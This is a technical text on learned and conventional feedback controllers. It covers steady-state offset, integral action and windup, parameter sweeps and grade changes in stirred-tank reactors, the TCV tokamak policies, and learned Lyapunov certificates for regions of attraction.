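A loop can tolerate plenty of extra gain and delay and still settle away from its target. The error that remains after transients have died out is the steady-state offset. In the scalar loop from the opening section, suppose a small constant load d pushes the state at every sample, so that next x = 0.8x + u + d. To hold x at zero, the policy would have to output −d, but near the target it outputs −0.3x, which is zero when x is zero. The state therefore drifts until the policy's correction and the state's own decay together cancel the load, which happens at x = 2d. Without control it would settle at 5d. A steeper policy would leave a smaller offset but tolerate less delay.

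The same problem affects any policy that maps current measurements to actions, unless one of the measurements reveals the load. Training can hide the problem if the simulated load is constant. With a load of 0.3, for example, training can produce the policy u = −0.3x − 0.3, which holds x at exactly zero. On a plant with a load of −0.3, x settles at −1.2 under the same policy.

A model error has a similar effect when the target isn't zero. Holding x at a target r takes a steady action of 0.2r, so the policy u = 0.2r + 0.3(r − x) has no offset in the simulator at any target. If the real plant loses 25% of its state per sample instead of 20%, x settles at 0.91r. Further training on the same simulator wouldn't help, because the policy already has no offset there.

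### Adding up the error

Integral action removes the offset by keeping a running sum z of all past errors and using it in the command, for example u = −0.3x − 0.06z. The sum stops changing only when the error x is zero, so if the loop settles at all, it settles on target, whatever the load and the plant's exact parameters. The correction then comes from z, which settles at d/0.06.

Adding the sum also stops the oscillation that a sustained disturbance of 1.5 caused in the opening section, because x returns to zero, where the policy responds gently and the loop is stable.

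Adding the sum reduces the delay margin near the target from eight samples to four. Integral action also doesn't correct sensor errors, so if the sensor reads one unit too high, the controller holds the true value one unit too low.

### The TCV controllers

TCV is a research tokamak at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the first learned policies to control its plasma, which EPFL developed with the AI company DeepMind. Each policy is a feedforward network, which has no memory from one step to the next. It takes in 92 magnetic and coil-current measurements, along with the targets, and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It must finish each calculation within 50 microseconds.

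One of the targets is the plasma current, which the coils sustain by induction, as in a transformer. The voltage required depends on the plasma's resistance, which the policy can't measure directly. Degrave and colleagues used domain randomization, with a new resistance for every training run. Their simulator also gave the power supplies a fixed bias and a random offset that changed between runs. A memoryless policy can learn to cancel the fixed bias, but the random offset acts as an unknown load.

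On the real machine, the plasma current had a root-mean-square error of 0.62 kA during a discharge with targets of up to 150 kA, where the aim was to stay within 5 kA. In four more demanding experiments, the error ranged from 0.50 to 3.5 kA. These figures include both constant offsets and fluctuations. Degrave and colleagues acknowledged a steady-state error in some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation. They suggested recurrent policies as a remedy but warned that these might adapt too closely to the simulator.

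Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, report that the 2022 policies had a significant bias in plasma current. They kept the feedforward network and gave it an extra input, the average of all plasma-current errors since the start of the run:

average error at step t = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ) ÷ t

They tested this in one-second simulations of a plasma that started close to its constant targets. They trained three policies with the average and three without, each from a different random seed. The average considerably reduced the bias in plasma current, although they give no percentage. Shape errors were slightly higher with the average, but comparable.

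In another of their simulations, a policy trained for a plasma current of 150 kA had an average error of 0.5 kA at that target. Without retraining, the average error was 2.8 kA at a target of 160 kA and 5.7 kA at 170 kA, about 28% of the change in target in both cases. An offset would produce this pattern, though part of each error may be oscillation.

The trials on TCV tested other improvements. Tracey and colleagues compared an older policy, a newly trained one, and one trained with a stricter reward for shape accuracy, all on a plasma held in a constant shape.

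| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Newly trained | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Trained with a stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation, but on the machine the policy trained with it did worse than the newly trained one. Its error started low and grew during the discharge. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. With only one discharge per policy, chance could also explain the ranking. They do not report the plasma-current error on TCV for a policy that receives the average, so the evidence for this remedy comes from simulation.

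*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) takes the same general approach on another tokamak. It describes a single policy that maps raw magnetic measurements to actuator commands.

### What a running average can hold

Tracey and colleagues chose the average over the sum because it keeps the network's inputs in a convenient numerical range. But integral action works because the sum keeps its value when the error becomes zero and stays there. The average would instead halve every time the total running time doubled. The correction would fade with it, so the average can't counteract a constant load with zero error.

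In the scalar loop, suppose the policy is u = −0.3x − 2m, where m is the average of all errors so far. Under a constant load, m approaches x, and the loop settles at 0.4d instead of 2d. A larger weight on m would reduce the offset further but never to zero.

The average also reacts more slowly the longer the loop has been running. The table shows what happens when a load of 0.5 lasts for 1,000 samples and then changes to −0.5.

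| Policy | Error before the change | Largest error after it | 100 samples after | 1,000 samples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Running average | 0.2 | −1.75 | −1.2 | −0.25 |
| Sum of errors | 0 | −1.70 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of memory make the first reaction worse because they are still correcting for the old load. The sum recovers within about 25 samples. The average takes about 150 samples just to match the policy without memory, and would take about 1,500 if the first load had lasted 10,000 samples.

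This weakness may not matter much on TCV, where discharges last one to two seconds. The targets and plasma parameters were also constant during each simulated run, and an average works well under constant conditions. In a chemical plant that runs for months, the average would almost stop responding to new errors.

Tracey and colleagues mention an exponentially decaying average as an alternative. It would keep responding, but it would leave an offset because past values decay. If z in the scalar loop lost 1% of its value at every sample, the offset would be 0.15d. A recurrent network that learned to sum its errors would also leave an offset unless it learned to retain the sum exactly.

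### Other ways to add memory

The direct solution is to use the accumulated error, as Xing and colleagues did in their simulations of the EXL-50U tokamak, either as an extra input to the policy or as a small correction to its output. Any steady state then has zero measured error, whatever the network's weights. However, the accumulated error may leave the range covered in training. In the scalar loop, it must reach 8.3 for a load of 0.5 and 25 for a load of 1.5, so a network trained only on the smaller load would have to extrapolate.

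In *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022) use a policy network with two outputs for each actuator. The controller applies one output immediately. It accumulates the other over time and adds the total to the command. They trained 550 of these policies and 550 standard ones for each of two simulated tasks: holding the voltage of a small power grid as its load changed, and making the currents in an electric motor follow a target.

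To measure the offset, they held each of 20 loads or targets for 500 steps, discarding the first 100 steps on the grid and the first 200 on the motor. The table gives the average square root of the remaining error, scaled to the system's limits, for the best policy of each kind and for a conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller.

| Task | Standard policy | With accumulated output | PI controller |
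|---|---|---|---|
| Grid voltage | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Motor current | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The accumulated output reduced this measure by 48% on the grid and 62% on the motor. (The paper gives 52% and 38%, which are the share of the error that remained.) On the grid, the PI controller did no better, so measurement noise probably accounts for most of the remaining error. On the motor, the PI controller almost eliminated the error, but the learned policy did not.

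A likely reason is that the sum used by Weber and colleagues stops changing when the network's second output is zero, rather than when the error is zero, as in a PI controller. Training may place that point slightly off target. In the scalar loop, if the network adds −0.06(x − 0.1) to the command at each sample, x settles at 0.1 under any small load. A policy that outputs changes in a valve's position has the same weakness. The results also depend on training. Among all 550 motor policies of each kind, the median standard policy did slightly better over a full test run than the median policy with the accumulated output.

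Combining a learned policy with a conventional PI loop removes the offset only in the variable that the loop controls. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to hold a reactant's concentration near a reference value in a simulated chemical reactor where only two temperatures were measured. Their network calculates a valve opening from those temperatures, and a PI loop drives the difference between the actual and calculated openings to zero. At steady state, the valve opening matches the network's output, as it would with a memoryless policy, but the concentration can still differ from its reference value. Zhuo and colleagues therefore continue training on the process itself when the reactor's volume differs from the volume in the model.

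Another option is to change the reward. A squared-error reward gives little incentive to correct small offsets, because it penalizes an error of 0.1 only a hundredth as much as an error of 1. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) adds an integral term to such a reward and reports smaller steady-state errors. But a policy without memory can't correct for a load it has no way to detect, whatever reward it was trained with. Weber and colleagues also conclude that reward design alone does not solve the problem.

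### Windup

Summing errors causes a problem called windup when the actuator reaches its limit. The actuator cannot correct the remaining error, so the sum keeps growing. When the load disappears, the controller keeps driving the actuator in the same direction until errors of the opposite sign have cancelled the excess.

Suppose the actuator in the scalar loop can supply at most 0.3 in either direction, and a load of 0.4 lasts for 50 samples. The state settles at 0.5 while the sum grows to about 26. After the load disappears, the actuator stays at its limit for another 16 samples and drives the state to −1.44. If the controller stops adding to the sum whenever the command exceeds the limit, the state reaches only −0.30.

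Weber and colleagues use a similar correction, reducing the accumulated total in proportion to the part of the command that the actuator cannot deliver. A learned policy needs this correction in training as well as in operation, because otherwise it may learn from totals that the corrected controller would never produce.

### A test for offset

The experimenter should apply constant loads in both directions, over the expected range and at several targets. A policy with a built-in correction can look perfect under loads in one direction, as in the example with loads of 0.3 and −0.3. Adding a constant to every command in software produces a constant load without physically disturbing the plant.

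Each load has to last for several settling times. In the scalar loop with integral action, a load of 0.5 leaves an error of 0.40 after 10 samples, but less than 0.01 after 28. An experimenter who stopped at 10 samples would mistake the remaining error for a steady-state offset. If the policy uses a running average, the experimenter should also change the load late in a long run, when the average responds most slowly.

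Testers should fix the tolerance before the test. Xing and colleagues, for example, count the plasma as settled once it has stayed within 5 mm of its target for 20 milliseconds. For a noisy signal, the mean signed error measures offset better than the root-mean-square error, which noise increases. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent between samples, averaging 400 readings gives a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to check a tolerance of about 0.1.

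To reveal windup, a final test should apply a load larger than the actuator can counteract and then remove it. This test needs a safe limit on how far the state may move.

If a controller has true integral action on the measured error, every steady state within the actuator's range has zero measured error, so the experimenter only has to show that the loop settles. With a memoryless policy, a running average or a network that chooses its own increments, a small offset at one load does not guarantee a small offset at another.

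## A stirred-tank reactor: wrong parameters, changed throughput and new product grades

Engineers tune or train a controller for one version of a plant, but the plant then changes. Catalysts age, deposits build up on cooling surfaces, and the owners change the throughput or the product. The standard plant for studying such changes is the continuous stirred-tank reactor (CSTR), a vessel with a steady inflow of reactants and an equal outflow. A stirrer keeps the contents uniform, so a few differential equations can describe them. Many of these reactors have a jacket through which coolant flows. Hein and Labisch (2021), in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, note that the chemical industry widely uses these reactors to make fine chemicals, pigments, polymers and medical products.

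An exothermic reaction releases heat and speeds up as it gets hotter, which can give the reactor several steady states. Take an uncooled tank in which feed at 300 K replaces the contents once a minute on average. If all of the reactant reacted, the liquid would warm by 100 K. The reaction's rate constant in units of 1/minute is k = exp(10,000/350 − 10,000/T), so it equals 1 at 350 K. At steady state, a fraction k/(1 + k) of the reactant has reacted, and the temperature T satisfies

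T = 300 + 100·k/(1 + k)

This equation has three solutions: 301 K, where almost nothing reacts; 350 K, where half of the reactant reacts; and 397 K, where 97% does. The tank returns to 301 K or 397 K after a small disturbance, but not to 350 K. At 350 K, one extra degree increases the heat from the reaction about twice as much as it increases the heat carried away by the outflow. The deviation doubles about every 20 seconds until the tank approaches one of the other two states. Operators may still want the middle state, because the cold one makes almost no product and the hot one may spoil it, but the reactor needs a controller to stay there.

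### Half the flow, twice the dead time

Turndown means running a plant well below its design throughput, and it changes how even a tank with no reaction in it behaves. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 liters of water, with 100 liters flowing through it per minute. A heater warms the tank, and a thermometer measures the temperature at the end of an outlet pipe that holds 100 liters.

At half the flow, each kilowatt warms half as much passing water, so the steady-state gain doubles. The time constant, which is the tank's volume divided by the flow, also doubles. The dead time doubles too, because the water takes twice as long to travel through the pipe. The initial slope of the response stays the same because it depends only on the amount of water in the tank. At either flow, the tank warms at 0.0144 K per minute just after the heater's power rises by 1 kW.

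The table shows the effect on a proportional controller that adds 35 kW for each degree of error. The last column gives a hypothetical case in which the dead time does not change.

| | Full flow | Half flow | Half flow, dead time unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state gain | 0.144 K/kW | 0.287 K/kW | 0.287 K/kW |
| Time constant | 10 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Dead time | 1 min | 2 min | 1 min |
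| Upper gain margin | 3.25 | 1.63 | 3.19 |
| Delay margin | 2.60 min | 1.34 min | 2.34 min |

Doubling the gain and time constant alone hardly affects the gain margin. At the frequencies that matter for stability, the response depends mostly on the initial slope, which is the ratio of gain to time constant and so stays the same when both double. The longer dead time causes nearly all of the reduction in the margin. The loop can tolerate a total delay of 3.6 minutes at full flow and 3.3 minutes at half flow, but the pipe accounts for one minute of this at full flow and two at half flow.

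The gain margin of this loop is exactly proportional to the flow. It falls to one at 31% of the design flow, and below that the temperature oscillates with growing amplitude although no equipment has failed. With integral action added, at an integral time of 10 minutes, the gain margin drops slightly faster, from 3.13 at full flow to 1.49 at half flow.

An engineer can compensate by lowering the controller's gain as the flow falls. A learned policy could do the same only if it receives the flow as an input and its training included low flows.

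### How to sweep the parameters

In a parameter sweep, the engineer keeps the policy's weights fixed and runs the policy on many versions of the simulated plant, each with different parameters. If training used domain randomization, the sweep should extend beyond the parameter ranges used there.

1. Choose the uncertain parameters and take their ranges from plant data. Conversion measured at several temperatures gives a range for the reaction rate. Heat balances from before and after cleaning give one for heat transfer. Delivery records show how much the feed composition varies, and small steps at several valve openings show how the valve's gain varies.
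2. Vary one parameter at a time across its full range. This shows which parameters matter and exposes mistakes in the simulator.
3. Vary the parameters jointly, including combinations of their extreme values.
4. Judge each run against limits set in advance, such as a maximum temperature, a settling time and a steady-state offset, and record its score too.
5. Between a passing run and a failing one, test intermediate values to locate the failure boundary.

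The heated tank shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose the heater can deliver up to 1.7 times the commanded change in power, and the flow can fall to half. The remaining gain margin is 1.91 with only the heater error, 1.63 with only the flow halved, and 0.96 with both, so the loop is unstable when they occur together. A sweep that varies one parameter at a time would miss this instability, however finely it divides each range.

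The search method also affects which failures a test finds. If the heater factor ranges from 0.6 to 1.7 and the flow from 50% to 120% of design, only about 0.1% of the rectangle of combinations is unstable. A sweep of 500 random points would miss this region 59% of the time, while testing the rectangle's four corners finds the failure at once. But corners alone can miss failures in the interior, and a full grid soon becomes too large. With five values per parameter, four parameters require 625 runs and eight require 390,625. Random sampling works with any number of parameters and estimates how common failures are. A worst-case search uses an optimizer to choose each new plant to test, moving towards the least stable or worst-performing one. It finds rare failures well but can get stuck at a local worst case, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exist. A practical sweep would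 combine corners, random points and worst-case searches from several starting points.

The dangerous corner can also be one where the gain is too low. Suppose the controller of the exothermic tank cools the feed by 1.2 K for each degree above the 350 K target, and the feed responds instantly. The loop needs at least 1.08 K of cooling per degree to remain stable. If the reaction is 10% faster, it needs 1.18 K, which the controller still provides. If the cooler is 5% too weak, it provides 1.14 K, which is enough for the original reaction but not for the faster one. The loop therefore becomes unstable only when both errors occur together.

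The signs of the errors matter as well. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses a CSTR in which species A converts reversibly to B, and the goal is to make as much B as possible with little energy. The controller's model has a forward rate constant that is 10% too high and a backward one that is 5% too low, so their ratio, which determines the equilibrium, is 16% too high. If both constants were 10% too high, the ratio would be correct. A sweep should include errors with the same sign and errors with opposite signs, because the sizes of the errors alone don't show how much the model overestimates the yield.

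### Disturbances, wrong parameters and new operating points

Reactor studies often use "robust" for three different properties: rejecting feed disturbances, tolerating wrong parameters, and working at new operating points. Wrong parameters can destabilize a linear loop, as on Doyle's plant, but outside disturbances cannot. A new operating point changes the local behavior of a nonlinear plant even if every parameter is correct. These properties can overlap in a reactor, because a large feed disturbance also moves the operating point, but testing one provides little evidence about the others.

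In *PC-Gym*, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) published a set of simulated chemical processes, including a cooled CSTR, for comparing learned controllers. They compared the controllers with nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC), which repeatedly simulates possible future actions and applies the first step of the best sequence. They gave the NMPC a perfect model and every future disturbance, so it served as an upper limit on performance.

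In one experiment, they trained one policy with soft actor-critic (SAC) and another with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Each policy's task was to hold the reactor at 340 K while the feed temperature stepped from 350 K to a random value between 330 and 370 K and later returned to 350 K. The table shows how far each policy's score fell short of NMPC's, on a normalized scale.

| Feed-temperature step | SAC | DDPG |
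|---|---|---|
| Within the training range (mean of 10 steps) | 76.58 | 138.97 |
| To 375 K, outside the range | 525.08 | 408.3 |

The SAC policy performed better than the DDPG policy inside the training range but worse outside it. It reacted more aggressively, which helped with familiar disturbances but caused a large temperature spike at 375 K. An engineer who compared the two only within the training range would therefore have chosen the policy that handled the larger step worse.

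The size of the increase is harder to interpret because the step to 375 K is 25 K, while a random step within the range averages 10 K. In a linear loop, this difference alone would make squared errors grow about 4.7 times. The SAC policy's shortfall grew 6.9 times and the DDPG policy's 2.9 times. Both policies also had a considerable offset, which would not grow in proportion to the step. A test at 370 K, just inside the range, would have separated the effect of a large step from that of an unfamiliar one. The experiment did not change any of the reactor's parameters.

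Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions*, tested a controller under disturbances and modest setpoint changes together. The controller predicts only three steps (54 seconds) ahead and uses a learned function to estimate the cost after that. The plant was a simulated Van de Vusse reactor, in which the desired product B forms from A and then turns into an unwanted product. The feed concentration drifted randomly, and a new setpoint between 0.7 and 0.9 mol/L arrived every hour. Over five random seeds, the learned function reduced the squared error by an average of 80.5% (range 77.1% to 85.6%) compared with the same three-step controller without any estimate of later costs. This is a weak baseline, and a predictive controller with a longer horizon would have been a harder test.

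The setpoints also avoid the operating range where this reactor is difficult to control. The controller adjusts the dilution rate, which is the flow divided by the volume. According to the published equations, raising the dilution rate from low values increases the concentration of B, but the effect weakens as the rate rises. At the highest allowed rate, 60 per hour, a small increase has about a tenth of the effect it has at the 0.9 mol/L setpoint. Above roughly 77 per hour, raising the rate reduces the concentration, so a controller that increased the flow to correct a shortage of B would make it worse. Between 0.7 and 0.9 mol/L, the size of this effect changes only by a factor of about 1.5.

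The plant and the controller's model used the same reaction rates. Li and Lee state that robustness to a mismatch between plant and model needs a separate test. They add that more simulated runs reduce sampling error but cannot remove bias in the simulator. Their controller also estimates the uncertainty in its learned function, but only on the assumption that the model is correct.

Zhuo and colleagues, whose network sets a coolant valve from two temperatures, tested it under random variation in the feed temperature with a standard deviation of 2.8°C. Their network's average reward was −0.84, against −0.90 for a network fitted to steady-state data and −3.23 for a fixed temperature setpoint. Its reward also had a lower variance, 0.72 against 1.37 and 4.82. The only model mismatch they tested was a reactor volume 2.5% smaller than the model's, which they used to compare further training of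 the policy with training from scratch. That comparison shows how well the method adapts, but an engineer deploying a fixed policy would need to know how far the volume can change before that policy fails.

### Changing from one product to another

A grade is a version of a product with its own specification, such as a polymer with a particular density. A continuous plant keeps running during a grade change, and its output can't be sold until it meets the new specification. A grade change is a good test of a nonlinear controller because it takes the plant through a wide range of conditions, including some at which the plant doesn't normally operate at steady state.

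The tank's final state can depend on the direction in which the feed temperature changes. If the feed to the uncooled exothermic tank warms slowly from 300 K while the tank is in its cold state, that state disappears at a feed temperature of 315.2 K and the tank heats up to about 415 K. Cooling the feed back to 300 K does not restore the cold state, because the hot state persists until the feed falls below 287.6 K. A test that raised the feed temperature only to 315 K would miss both the jump and the difficulty of reversing it.

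*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) tested both directions of a grade change on a simulated polymerization reactor. The policies learned offline, from recorded data only. For startup and for each direction of the grade change, the researchers recorded 100 runs of 100 hours under PI controllers with random settings. One policy used behavior cloning, which copies the recorded actions. Another used implicit Q-learning, which favors recorded actions that led to high rewards. The researchers also tested both policies with a correction that adjusts each action to reduce a learned estimate of the setpoint error.

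The scores are averages over 100 runs. For each task, 0 is the worst recorded PI run and 100 the best.

| Controller | Startup | 350 to 355 K, less polymer | 355 to 350 K, more polymer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI runs in the data | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behavior cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behavior cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

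Behavior cloning scored well in one direction and close to the worst PI run in the other, where it approached the target concentration too slowly. Testing only one direction could therefore have made it look either good or poor. The paper describes the change to 355 K as more dangerous, because a runaway reaction begins at around 365 K, but later calls the return to 350 K the most difficult of the three tasks. Both descriptions may be right, since the return could be safer but still harder to score well on.

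The startup results also show why an engineer should record the worst run. The correction lowered the average score of implicit Q-learning from 98.6 to 96.7 but raised its lowest score from 72.7 to 81.1.

These tests covered fewer conditions than a production schedule would involve. Every run began at equilibrium and contained a single transition. The training buffer held 20,100 records, about as many as one task produced, so each task probably had its own policy. In a plant, one policy would have to make both changes repeatedly, sometimes starting one before the previous one had settled. The test reactor also had the same parameters as the reactor that produced the training data.

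A related study by Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), *HOFLON*, covers startup of a similar reactor and a grade change on a simulated paper machine. At each step, the HOFLON controller searches for the action with the highest predicted long-term reward, minus penalties for sudden moves and for combinations of state and action unlike those in the training data. On the paper machine, the task was to raise the weight of the paper from 64 to 102 g/m² and the ash content from 7% to 17% while keeping the moisture at 9%. Over 100 runs, HOFLON's average reward was higher than that of both the PI runs and implicit Q-learning. All of these tests used the conditions that had produced the training data.

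The model of the paper machine is linear with fixed coefficients, so the simulated machine responds the same way at every grade. The test shows that the controller can coordinate four inputs, but not how well it performs when a new grade changes the plant's behavior. The study tested only one of the 42 possible transitions between the machine's seven grades.

The two studies' startup results also disagree. Implicit Q-learning was far better than the average PI run in the earlier study but worse than the PI runs in *HOFLON*. The earlier version used neural networks that output changes in the two inputs, while the later one used decision trees that output the inputs themselves. The rewards and measurements also differed. We therefore can't reliably predict how a particular controller will behave from its learning algorithm alone.

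PI control is also a weak baseline for these tasks. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that the theory behind PID control assumes a linear plant, and that a PID controller can enforce a temperature limit only indirectly, through its tuning. Both Durkin studies cite full-scale polyethylene plants where model predictive control made grade changes 25 to 50% faster, but neither study compares its learned policies with a model predictive controller. The earlier study cites work from 2023 in which policies trained in simulation performed about as well as tuned NMPC.

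The next table summarizes what each study changed.

| Study | Feed disturbance | Wrong parameters | New operating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloor and colleagues, feed-temperature test | steps to 330–370 K, then 375 K | none | none |
| Li and Lee | random feed concentration | none | setpoints of 0.7–0.9 mol/L |
| Zhuo and colleagues | random feed temperature | volume 2.5% smaller, with further training | none |
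| Durkin and colleagues, polymer reactor | none reported | none reported | startup and one grade change in both directions |
| Durkin and colleagues, *HOFLON* | none reported | none reported | startup and one grade change in one direction |

There is therefore little evidence on grade changes with wrong parameters. None of these studies tested a fixed policy on a grade change while varying the reaction rate or heat transfer, although a real grade change would always involve some error in both.

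### Testing the edges of the operating window

A more demanding test would take one policy, with its weights fixed, through the following sequence without resetting the plant or the policy's memory between steps:

- Start the plant from cold and bring it to the first grade.
- Change to the second grade, back to the first, and to the second again. Repeat this with less time between changes, so that the plant has not settled when the next one begins.
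- Hold the plant at every corner of its operating window. With a high and a low value for each of throughput, reactor temperature and feed temperature, there are eight corners.
- Reduce the load until the coolant valve is almost closed, and hold it there.
- Demand more cooling than the plant can supply, then return to normal conditions.

During each hold, the tester should apply a small step and wait for the response to settle. The wait must be longer at low throughput because the plant responds more slowly. The tester should also run the tests with extra delay at low throughput, where the dead time is longest.

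A valve near closure can still open but can hardly close any further, so the controller can correct errors in only one direction. The valve may also stick and then jump, and its gain can be very different from that at normal flow. The coolant valve of Zhuo and colleagues has a rangeability parameter of 50. In an ordinary equal-percentage valve with this value, both the flow and the change in flow per percent of travel are 50 times as large at the open end of the controllable range as at the nearly closed end. Moving the valve therefore has far less effect near closure, which is dangerous for an unstable reactor that needs a minimum controller gain.

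The return from a limit shows whether controllers that accumulate error suffer from windup, and whether a memoryless policy behaves sensibly in conditions that were rare in training. For an exothermic reactor, this test should be run in simulation, because a few minutes of insufficient cooling can start a runaway reaction.

### Between the tested points

However many conditions the engineer tests, the plant will mostly run at others. The engineer can estimate the result at an untested condition by interpolating between its tested neighbors, which works if the behavior changes smoothly and slowly between them. In the heated tank, tests at full and half flow give gain margins of 3.25 and 1.63. Interpolation predicts a margin of 2.44 at three-quarters flow, which is correct because the margin is proportional to the flow.

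Interpolating between tested temperatures fails badly in the exothermic tank. Suppose the operators set the temperature by adjusting the feed, and engineers test the tank at 325 K and 375 K. An extra degree increases the heating from the reaction by 0.85 degrees at 325 K and by 0.80 degrees at 375 K. Both values are below one, so the tank is stable without control at both temperatures. Interpolation predicts 0.83 at 350 K, but the true value is 2.04. Without control, the tank is unstable at every temperature from about 327 to 371 K. A controller that cools the feed by half a degree for each degree of error would pass at both tested temperatures and fail at 350 K.

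A steep region of the policy between two tested states can cause the same problem. The average score can also hide a failure if the plant passes quickly through the unstable range during grade changes but later has to stay there.

An engineer can check interpolation by testing the midpoint between neighboring points and comparing the result with the prediction. If they differ noticeably, the grid needs more points there. In the exothermic tank, a single test at 350 K would reveal the error. Agreement at the midpoint makes a failure between the points less likely, but there could still be a narrow one on either side of the midpoint.

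A sweep alone establishes only that the controller works at the points tested. To rule out failures between them, the engineer needs more information, such as a proven limit on how fast the behavior can change. If a stability margin is 0.6 at a tested temperature and cannot fall by more than 0.1 per degree, it stays positive within 6 degrees on either side. Tests less than 12 degrees apart with the same margin would then cover the whole range. Modares's certificates for cells of plant parameters serve a similar purpose, because each one covers every plant in its cell.

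## A pendulum and a quadrotor model: regions of attraction and learned certificates

A plant that passes its tests at every operating point can still fail after a large disturbance. The size of the disturbance it can recover from depends on its region of attraction. The direct way to estimate this region is to simulate the loop from many starting states and record which ones return to the operating point.

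A pendulum has two states, the angle and the angular velocity, so its map is two-dimensional, while the map for the scalar loop from the opening section is a line. Runs of that loop started at whole numbers from −6 to 6 converge, and those started farther out diverge. A few more runs locate the edges at the known values of ±6.29. Each run needs enough time to settle and a small enough time step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that a large step can make a converging trajectory look like a failure.

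A failed run shows that the loop does not converge from that starting state, at least in the simulator. Successful runs, as in a parameter sweep, prove nothing about the states between those tested. Suppose the policy in the scalar loop has a narrow fault and outputs u = 5 whenever x is between 3.4 and 3.6. The next state is then about 7.8, and the loop diverges. Starts between −4.71 and −4.59 also diverge, because the state enters the faulty range after one sample. All 13 runs from whole numbers between −6 and 6 still converge, because none of them enters that range.

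A finer grid would find this fault, but fifty values for each of a pendulum's two states already require 2,500 runs. A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has six states, so the same grid would require 15.6 billion runs.

### Lyapunov conditions and level sets

A Lyapunov function V can cover all the states between the grid points at once. It has to meet two conditions in the region that the engineer checks:

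- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V falls along every trajectory. In a sampled loop, this means V(next x) < V(x) for every x except the target. In continuous time, where f(x) is the rate of change of the state, it means ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0.

These conditions alone don't prove that every start in the checked region converges, because a trajectory may leave the region while V is still falling. For example, a loop with two state variables might, at each sample, rotate the state by 45° around a target at the origin and bring it 10% closer. If V is the distance from the target, V falls at every sample. If an engineer checks only the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1, the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27), which is outside the square, where the loop might behave differently. The circle of radius 1 around the target fits inside the square, and every start inside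 it converges, because a trajectory could leave the circle only if V rose.

The states where V is at most some constant c form a level set, like the circle in this example. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, state that in continuous time, a closed and bounded level set is an inner estimate of the region of attraction if V falls everywhere in it except at the target. In a sampled loop, a single step could jump over the edge of the checked region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore find the smallest value of V among the states just outside the region that the system can reach in one step, and certify only starting states with a lower V.

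A certified region is only a lower bound on the true region of attraction, and its size depends on the choice of V. In the scalar loop, V = |x| certifies exactly the true region, up to |x| = 6.29. Setting V = x for positive x and V = 2|x| for negative x certifies much less. The loop takes x = 3.8 to −2.06, so this V rises from 3.8 to 4.12. The largest level set in which it always falls runs from −1.83 to 3.67, less than half of the true region.

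### Learning from counterexamples

For most nonlinear plants, nobody can write down a good V by hand. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, trained a neural network to serve as V for a simulated pendulum, and it certified more of the true region than standard candidates. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained the policy and V together. *PolarNet* (2026) describes the scheme that several later methods share:

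1. A learner adjusts the policy and V until they meet the conditions at a finite set of sampled states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its set and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that no violation exists, the engineer computes the largest level set that fits inside the region.

An example with one adjustable number shows how this works. In the scalar loop, the policy is fixed, V is x for positive x and w|x| for negative x, and V must fall everywhere between −6 and 6. The learner starts with w = 2. The verifier returns x = 5, which goes to −4.1 and raises V from 5 to 8.2. Correcting this requires w below 1.22, so the learner sets w to 1.2. The verifier then returns x = 6, which goes to −5.8 and raises V from 6 to 6.96. The learner lowers w to 1, and the verifier proves that no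 violation remains, which certifies every start from −6 to 6.

Real networks have far more weights, so researchers simplify the task. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos build V by adding a positive quadratic term to (φ(x) − φ(0))², where φ is the network's output. This V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy to imitate an LQR controller, because training from random weights often fails.

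Counterexamples mainly help when the policy and V already work almost everywhere. Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-state cart-pole system. Training on counterexamples alone never produced a certificate. Their first training stage alone produced policies that converged in every simulation but always failed the formal check. When they followed that stage with counterexample training, all five training runs passed the check.

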